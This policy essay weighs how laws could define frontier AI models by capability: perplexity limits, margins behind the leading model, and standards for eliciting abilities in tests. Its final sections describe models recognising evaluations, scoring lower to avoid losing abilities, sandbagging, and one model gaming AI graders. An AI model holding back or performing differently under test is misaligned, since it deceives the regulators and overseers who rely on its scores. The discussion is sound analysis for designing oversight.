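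METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A legislature could regulate models that can do a full day's work on their own, and most readers would understand the rule without knowing any statistics. But the law would have to specify the tasks and the success rate, because a model that finishes a day's work half the time may manage only much shorter tasks if it has to succeed nine times out of ten. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, says that METR's longer tasks also require more specialised knowledge than its short ones. A rising horizon may therefore reflect better knowledge of programming as well as a greater ability to keep working through long tasks.

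The ADeLe Team's method produces a profile of a model's abilities rather than a single number. The team drew up 18 scales for different demands that a task can make, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. They rate each test question on every scale, then plot how often a model succeeds as each demand rises. They can compare the resulting profile with the demands of a task the model has never seen.

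They checked these predictions on 15 models by measuring how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and the method scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on new kinds of task. None of the other yardsticks has comparable evidence that it predicts performance outside its own tests. The same researchers found that MMLU-Pro, the first test in the Joint Research Centre's basket, measures several abilities that its designers do not claim for it. The claimed and measured abilities overlapped by only 17%.

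The drawback for a lawmaker is that someone must decide which of the 18 scales count and how to combine them into a legal threshold. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies the ADeLe scales to a different legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. It reduces them to four broad domains and leaves the thresholds for others to set. The report belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as the principal-component proposal, so the EU has received two incompatible scoring systems for two related definitions in the same law. The ADeLe Team also acknowledges that its scales date from early 2025 and need a new version for today's much stronger models.

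### Perplexity

All these methods rely on tests that someone has to write and replace. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and needs no exam questions. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so a lower figure is better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

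Pretraining loss comes between compute and capability in the chain from compute to risk, so it is one step closer to risk than compute is. It also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations misses. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

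Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. This would be an industry standard, but a legislature could set similar limits in law. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) quotes Pachocki's expectation of "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one company splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 30, the average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second model has crossed a limit set in that range. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this if everyone used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis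 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think an outside body could put together a shared data set fairly easily.

The more serious problem is that the measure covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

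| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among open-weight models of equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume that this also holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

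Kaplan has two further objections, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the first problem. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They would still adopt the limit, with competent auditors to catch such tricks, because an imperfect standard could be improved later.

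Kaplan would instead track a capability score taken after all training is complete, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best of their time. If that count includes reinforcement learning, those models fall below every American compute threshold.

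### General ability or specific danger

All the measures so far assess a model's general capability, but the laws name specific harms. Vanschoren, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre formula, addresses this gap in a companion report, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). The report argues that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model can score below the leaders on general tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that uses both general capability and safety benchmark results to help decide whether a model belongs in the regulated class.

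General tests have the advantage of being ready to use. Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks for cyberattacks as fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, many of them narrow and some with unreliable questions written by AI models. General ability may also indicate dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

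Safety benchmarks also vary in what they measure. Some, such as AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, check whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. But a developer could avoid a trigger based on refusals by training the model to refuse. A trigger for specific dangers should therefore cover what the model can do with its refusals removed, as President Biden's order did.

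To save money, Vanschoren would begin by giving every model cheap tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that score above a set level, show warning signs or are meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would get detailed safety tests. This brings back part of the problem the report set out to solve, because a model with modest general capability but unusual skill in virology could score below that level, pass the quick checks, which do not cover biology, and never take the biological weapons test. Adding a short biology test and a short hacking test to the first round would close much of this gap at little cost.

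The kind of ability that should count depends partly on the duty. Under Heim and Koessler's rule that crude measures should trigger only light duties, a general score is enough to justify asking a developer to notify the regulator and run further tests. But it is a poor reason to require expensive protection against biological weapons for a model that excels at mathematics and has no ability in biology. A test of the danger itself should trigger a duty like that.

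## Defining the covered models relative to the current best

A fixed cutoff that covers only the leading models will soon cover weaker ones too. Hobbhahn and colleagues set their example cutoff at GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By September 2026, every 2026 model that Epoch AI had scored was at least 13 points above GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A frontier-relative definition covers models based on their distance from the current best, so the cutoff rises as the best models improve. European law already contains such a definition, but it doesn't specify the distance as a number.

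### What Article 3(64) leaves open

Under Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if they equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, a definition that *Recital 111* repeats. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. If only the best model counted, a rival would have to equal it to be covered, and the class would often have one member. The plural "models" suggests a group, and a new model that matches the group's weakest member has matched one of the most advanced.

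Hobbhahn and colleagues would set the capability threshold between the least capable model in the leading group and the most capable model outside it, and review it every six months. Models that fell below a raised threshold would no longer be covered. But the authority has to decide which models belong to the leading group before it can set the threshold, so test scores only help classify later models.

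The leading model can also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top general score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The definition leaves unclear whether a model must match the leaders in every subject or only overall.

Unreleased models probably don't count. Article 3(63) excludes from "general-purpose AI model" any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting it on the market. A company's best internal model therefore can't raise the standard for everyone else. This is practical, because outsiders seldom have a score for such a model. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

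The definition is harder to apply when a developer has withdrawn the leading model. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index in June 2026, but Anthropic then suspended access to it after a U.S. government directive, as the news site ProPakistani reported. The word "recorded" suggests that such a model still counts, since its score stays on record. Developers might then face a standard that no available product meets. If the model did not count, the threshold would drop until access resumed, and models that had left the class would return to it in the meantime.

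The definition also doesn't specify who should record the scores. Under the recital, the Commission's AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society about thresholds and benchmarks, but it isn't asked to keep a register of scores. Government bodies could do this work. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time.

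The choice of record can change which model ranks higher, even when both records come from the same organization. Epoch AI's September data put Claude Fable 5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7, but another Epoch AI table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0.

### A margin in points or in time

A legislature could replace "the most advanced" with arithmetic. Let L be the leader's score, S the score of the model in question, and m a margin that the law fixes. The rule covers the model if

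S ≥ L − m

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on November 9, 2026 with a score of 174. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A 14-point margin sets the threshold at 174 − 14 = 160, and so in principle covers models up to about a year behind the leader.

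When a new leading model scores 188, the line rises to 174. Fable 5.2 is then only just inside the class, and GPT-6 Astra, with 169, is outside it, even though Astra itself hasn't changed. If OpenAI's duties for Astra depend on this definition alone, they end on the day someone releases the new leader.

The conversion from points to time works only when the leading model is on the trend. In mid-November, Epoch AI's fitted trend stood at 168, and Fable 5.2 was about six points above it. A 14-point margin therefore put the cutoff at about 160, which GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to pass, in late April 2026. The margin corresponded to less than seven months, not a year.

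A law could avoid this by measuring the lag directly and covering every model that scores at least as high as the best model of a year earlier. On November 9, 2025, the best model was GPT-5 Pro, with a score of 150.3, so the line would be almost ten points lower. Developers would also know the line a year in advance, whatever their rivals released in the meantime, unless old scores were revised. This version of the rule seems better for a legal duty.

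### Fixed, top-N and margin rules compared

A top-N rule covers a set number of the best models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

The table below compares a fixed line at 160, a top-three rule and a 14-point margin. For brevity, it assumes that the whole market in November 2026 consists of five real models. The score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Three invented models then enter the market, and the best scores 188.

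| Model | Score | Fixed line at 160 | Top three | 14-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented leader | 188 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Invented second model | 184 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Invented third model | 178 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Covered | Covered, then drops out | Covered |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Covered | Covered, then drops out | Covered, then drops out |
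| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | Covered | Covered, then drops out | Covered, then drops out |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | Covered | Not covered | Covered, then drops out |
| GLM-5.2 | 152 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Number covered, before and after | | 4, then 7 | 3, then 3 | 4, then 4 |

A fixed score threshold covers more models every year. A rule that covers only the top three models keeps the regulator's workload constant, but it would pick three even if ten were equally good. One company could also push other companies' models out of the top three by releasing several versions of the same model. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on a single day in July 2026. Counting only each developer's best model would stop one company from taking more than one place.

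A margin covers every model that scores close enough to the leader, which can be many in a tight race. In Epoch AI's September data, with Claude Fable 5 leading, a 14-point margin covers 49 models from ten developers. A five-point margin covers eight, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. The highest-scoring model it leaves out is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which misses the line by 0.15 points. The error range on Kimi K3's score is about five points wide, so the data can't reliably show which side of the line it belongs on.

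Epoch AI's newer scoring method could help define the covered models, because it gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. A law could require, for example, a 90% probability that a model is above the threshold before imposing burdensome duties.

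### The case for a moving line

Supporters of a moving threshold point out that the number of models above a fixed one grows quickly. In its middle case, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high cases range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The paper projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it in roughly the pattern of past years. In the middle case, only about 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so a threshold that moved with the largest run would cover far fewer models than a fixed one.

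These figures could undercount the models a law would cover, since they leave out variants made by further training and models too obscure for the database. They could also be too high. The middle case assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, but some developers have led the index with less. GPT-5 led it when it came out in August 2025, having used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's own speculative estimate. Many models could also pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, projects 103 to 306 foundation models above it by the end of 2028.

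The Center for Data Innovation calls duties on harmless models a "compliance tax." It wants CAISI to write a regularly updated definition in consultation with industry, and cites Article 3(64) as a precedent for one. But the think tank's proposed definition is based on capabilities that bear on catastrophic risk, so it need not compare models with the current best. The ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen is as dangerous in the fiftieth-best model as in the best. CAISI could keep that threshold fixed and change only the tests.

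Regular updates may also be slower than the think tank hopes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that an American agency needs between several months and several years to change a rule after public comment, and White House review can add months more. At 14 points a year, a two-year delay would leave the line 28 points out of date. The paper cites the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which set a threshold at a fixed number of operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed it, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete.

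Congress could allow a faster procedure, or it could write the margin formula into the statute so that the threshold changes without a new rule. If the formula were in the statute, whoever publishes the index would in effect decide which companies have legal duties.

### Whether duties should lapse

A model remains just as dangerous after a better one appears. In an offline experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the same model more than half a year behind the best closed models.

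A model can trail the best models in general capability and still lead in one dangerous skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of that skill. A rule that covers only models within a set margin of the best general score could exempt such a model while it was still among the best available at hacking.

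Coverage also depends on what rivals do. Fable 5.2 raised the best score from 169 to 174, so a 14-point margin would have raised the coverage threshold from 155 to 160 in one day. Epoch AI's September data contain 16 models between 155 and 160, including the best that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and xAI had released by then. Such jumps can come often. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no other model has led for much more than three months. Changing the threshold only on set dates would make compliance easier to plan, though it would still change for reasons outside a developer's control.

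Open-weight models are the strongest argument against letting duties lapse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies that can't be monitored. The developer can't recall the model. GLM-5.2 would have been inside a 14-point margin at its release in June 2026 and outside it by November, but every downloaded copy would still have worked.

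Better open-weight models would stay in the class only a little longer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Under a one-year lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro would leave the class after about nine months and Ergo after about six.

One reply is that society may have adapted by then. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That works only if the defences arrive in time. In the Firefox experiment, the fixes existed but had not reached users, and there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect a population against a new pathogen. The preparation time is also shrinking, as AISI found a gap of 4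 to 7 months on cyber abilities in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

One could also argue that an old model adds little danger once criminals can use a better one. This argument holds only if the better model is as easy to misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban them, so a criminal may well prefer an older open model whose use nobody monitors.

A more persuasive reply is that if lawmakers single out frontier models because nobody yet knows what they can do, the reason for doing so weakens as people study the models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this kind of definition "epistemic" and compares it with American chemicals law, which requires a licence for any substance that is not on the environmental regulator's list of known ones. A model would leave the class when regulators understood its abilities and risks,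 not when a competitor released something better. The drawback is that someone has to decide when regulators know enough. The EU AI Act leaves some room for such a decision, since the Commission may reassess a designated model at the developer's request.

Whether a model stays covered after newer models surpass it should probably depend on the duty. A duty to test a model before release provides most of its benefit by the time the model is a year old, so little is lost if it no longer applies. Reporting serious incidents takes little effort and remains useful for as long as people use the model.

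A legislature could also raise the threshold for new models but keep existing ones covered, much as Epoch AI's top-ten label depends on a model's rank at release. Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, would then stay covered after the threshold reached 174, while a new model with the same score would not be. That difference is hard to defend if the duties guard against a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. For those duties, the threshold should stay at the score where the danger begins until a regulator finds that defences can counter it.

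## Rules for how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities

A cutoff works only if everyone knows which score to compare with it. The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending in large part on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, added software or further training. If a law sets a cutoff but no standard of elicitation, whoever runs the test can largely decide whether a model scores above or below it.

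ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a striking recent example. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed on their first try. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results for the latest models:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
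|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A law with an 80% cutoff would cover only Claude Fable 5.2 if testers used the standard setup. If the law counted each model's best reported score, it would cover all three models, and Fable 5.2 would rank last instead of first.

### What a test setup includes

The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the earlier part of a game when the record gets too long.

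OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in ChatGPT, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

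The amount of reasoning a model does before each move also matters, but how much depends on the rest of the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% at the low level to 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, it was 35.2%, twice the score at the low level, which would be hard to explain to a court. On the adapted setup, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A law that fixed the reasoning level but not the memory would have let testers choose the more important setting. A spending limit would not have solved this either, because at maximum effort the adapted run cost less than the standard one, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

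Testers must also choose how many attempts to give the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the foundation's December 2024 tests of OpenAI's o3 on an older set of puzzles, first with 6 samples and then with 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute. The right number depends on the danger. If a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 20% of independent attempts, someone who can try ten times has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of succeeding. Hackers know at once when an attempt has worked, so the 89% figure is the relevant one for them. A novice who asks ten times for help with a biological weapon may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and gains much less from the extra attempts.

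Tools raise a similar problem. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test of whether a model can find flaws in software. A model with internet access may look up a flaw that someone else has found, but if testers remove that access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online.

Testers can also train the model further or build software around it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published methods for such cheap improvements and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase in compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than a twentyfold increase. At a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations does as well on that benchmark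 as an unimproved model trained with 10^26. Many of these methods are now standard in commercial products, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that large gains are still available on some tasks.

Even a modest gain in test scores can decide whether the law covers a model. Under the scoring formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues, one of the two invented models scored 0.53, below the threshold of 0.99. Five extra points on each of the four tests would add 0.05 × (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98), or about 0.51, which would raise the model's score to 1.04 and bring it under the law.

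### Which ARC-AGI-3 score a statute should use

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted setup measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The adapted score is better for a law about what a model can do once people have it. OpenAI's customers already get the memory settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so a test without them measures a setup that few people use.

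The argument for the standard setup is that it treats companies fairly, which matters most under a frontier-relative definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, responding to OpenAI's complaint, accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all of a company's customers, but not software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

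A legislature could borrow this distinction and require tests with every general-purpose feature the developer offers alongside the model. On ARC-AGI-3, that would probably mean using the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Testers may want to exclude tailored software because it may contain the programmers' intelligence instead of the model's. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with hand-built software, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is a good reason to exclude such software from a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker one in a safety law, since a criminal who builds tools for one attack doesn't need them to work on anything else. A tester could measure the model's contribution by running the same software with a much weaker model. If the weak model does almost as well,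 the software creates most of the danger, and putting duties on the stronger model's developer would achieve little.

### A fixed protocol

A law can set the standard for elicitation in several ways, which can give very different results. In the summer of 2026, three groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software one group built, which has a model write out each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan.

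| Tester and setup | Score | Closest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, official setup | 13.3% | A fixed protocol |
| OpenAI, with two of its own settings | 38.3% | The developer's best effort |
| Zeng and colleagues, with their own software | 95.35% | What a skilled outsider can reach |

The last score is somewhat inflated, because when Sol did badly on a game, the team reran it at a higher reasoning level and kept the better result. The games were also public, so the team could study them. Still, a 50% cutoff would cover Sol under the third standard, while its score under the first would fall far below the cutoff.

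Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a fixed protocol for the EU. On the four question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples, and runs at temperature 1, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Testers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs for each of the other tests. For longer tasks, the software must at least let the model run commands and Python programs and make targeted edits to code. The regulator could publish all this as ready-made code in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software.

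Two laboratories that follow such instructions should get nearly the same result, which is a great advantage in a legal dispute. The protocol understates what models can do, but Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this because they only want to measure differences between models. The regulator must therefore test the leading models in the same way. If the leading models were tested with elaborate setups and a new model with the plain protocol, the new model would look further behind than it is.

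Lowering the cutoff would not fully correct for understated scores, because the same instructions can understate some models' abilities more than others'. The adapted setup added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and about 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a setup that deletes it may lower their scores more than those of models that rely on it less.

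Testers may also struggle to follow their own protocol. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run on the partly secret set of games used for its official scores. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs in its September results cost more, between about $17,000 and $50,000. Overspending does little harm on a nonprofit's leaderboard, but a developer challenging a legal designation would ask the court to throw out the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating their instructions every six months and allowing the required software to be conservative, provided it does not fall too far behind current practice.

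### Best effort and the skilled outsider

A law could instead require developers to get the best performance they can. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, comes close. Signatories commit to using state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities. These must at least match both what realistic misusers could manage and the conditions in which people will use the model. But this part of the code applies to systemic-risk models, whose developers already carry the extra duties. A developer whose model is not yet in the class would have a much stronger reason to stop testing early.

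Developers know their models best, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether they tried hard to bring out a model's abilities. The effort also has no natural stopping point. A conscientious company that spends a month improving prompts and tools might push its model's score above the legal threshold, while a rival that spends a day on an equally capable model stays below it.

METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) offer a way to make the duty more definite. Testers separate the model's spurious failures, such as a refusal or an answer in the wrong format, from those that reflect a real lack of ability. A law could require developers to keep records of each test and deal with the spurious failures before they report a score. An inspector could then read a sample of the remaining failures and judge whether the developer had stopped too soon.

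Another standard would be the score that skilled outsiders could reach with stated resources, such as three engineers with $100,000 and four weeks. Patent law uses a similar hypothetical person, the "person skilled in the art", to decide whether an invention is obvious. The outsider standard suits a safety law because outsiders are the people who would misuse the model.

The law would have to specify which attacker the tests assume. Gekker and colleagues give an example in which the attackers are software developers employed at power stations and other critical infrastructure. They already know their employer's systems, so testing whether the model can research a target from outside adds little. The ability that matters is moving between computers inside the network without detection. Assuming a different attacker would require a different test and probably a different budget.

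The outsider's tools also change quickly. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how open-source software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Once such software is free to download, the imaginary team starts with it, so a model that was below the line last month may be above it now, even though nobody has changed the model. A legislature could judge the outsider by the tools available on a fixed date, but the score would then gradually become a less accurate measure of the danger.

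A real team also has to stand in for the imaginary one, and teams differ in skill. A regulator could hire the same team for every model or run a prize competition. Faisal reports that the 2026 ARC Prize contests drew 8,466 teams and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 reached 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. A competition can reveal a lot about what outsiders can achieve, but no government would hold an open one to test how well models help with biological weapons.

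### When the regulator gets a higher score

Hobbhahn and colleagues' protocol would also replace the developer's score with the regulator's if the regulator gets a substantially better score "with the same methods" that the developer claimed to use. This would catch a developer who ran the tests carelessly or reported them falsely, but not one who openly used weak methods. If OpenAI had tested Sol on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup and reported 13.3%, a regulator repeating the test would have got about the same score, so it could not have substituted the 38.3% under this rule.

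A broader rule could let the regulator use any general-purpose method available to the developer's customers on the day of the test. The developer would then have good reason to try those methods first. Such a rule would need to limit picking the best result, since scores vary from run to run. Suppose a model's scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of five runs will be about 52.3% on average, which is enough to cross a 52% threshold. The regulator should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and use their average. It should also define "substantially" beforehand. Gekker and colleagues advise agreeing on thresholds when designing an evaluation, because disputes do much more damage once the results are in.

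They also point out that errors in either direction do harm. If a test misses a dangerous ability, people make risky decisions based on its result. If it is too strict, it holds back useful models, and people may stop trusting it before a real danger appears. A fixed protocol with the broader override is cheap and probably good enough for light duties. Duties that require expensive protection against a particular danger need the outsider standard, with the model's refusals removed.

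### Who gains from a low score

A developer whose model is near the legal threshold can avoid legal duties with a low score, even though high scores attract customers. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software.

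Hobbhahn and colleagues count on this commercial pressure, since a company that deliberately scored low would make its product look bad. But the pressure works only if the regulator and customers look at the same score. Under a law based on the standard setup, OpenAI could have advertised 99.9% and reported 62.7% to the regulator, and both figures would have been true. A legislature could close this gap by counting any score that a developer publishes about its own model. Some developers would then publish fewer scores, but they would lose a selling point.

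Developers also have a much stronger commercial reason to show some abilities than others. OpenAI's announcement lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software. Hardly any customers want help making a pathogen, so a developer loses little if its model appears bad at it. Concern for reputation therefore gives developers the least reason to test thoroughly for one of the dangers that legislators fear most.

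Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. Carmakers have done the equivalent with emissions tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations.

### Models that underperform unasked

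A ban on rigging would not cover a model that holds back without its developer's knowledge. To hold back only in tests, a model has to notice that it is being tested, and models have been fairly good at that for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in that study.

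Some models have also scored differently depending on the consequences of the score. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and told them, in accompanying documents, that a high score would lead the developer to remove their mathematical ability. Several models scored lower than they did when the documents included no such penalty. A capability trigger also attaches consequences to high scores, and the statute will probably be in future models' training data. It is unknown whether the prospect of legal duties for their developer would change how they perform.

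If a model performs below its ability on some kinds of work, the way testers describe a task could decide whether the law covers the model. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of tasks when testers describe them as ordinary work, and 45% when testers describe them as a safety test. With a cutoff at 50%, the law would cover the model only if testers described the tasks as ordinary work.

Scores may also be too high when another AI model does the marking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns of sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra but also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that is what the user wanted.

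Further training is one remedy for sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that when models had been trained to hide an ability as an experiment, fine-tuning them on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring it back. A law could require this step for the most dangerous abilities, but testers would need demonstrations of the task, and demonstrations of weapons tasks are themselves dangerous to collect.

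A law can also treat high and low scores differently. A model that passes a hard test honestly has the ability, however the tester set up the test, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have been tested with poor tools, or may have held back. The law could therefore impose a duty based on a high score alone, but require a developer who relies on a low score to avoid that duty to show what the testers did to raise the score.

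## The problem that a model can be tested only after it is trained

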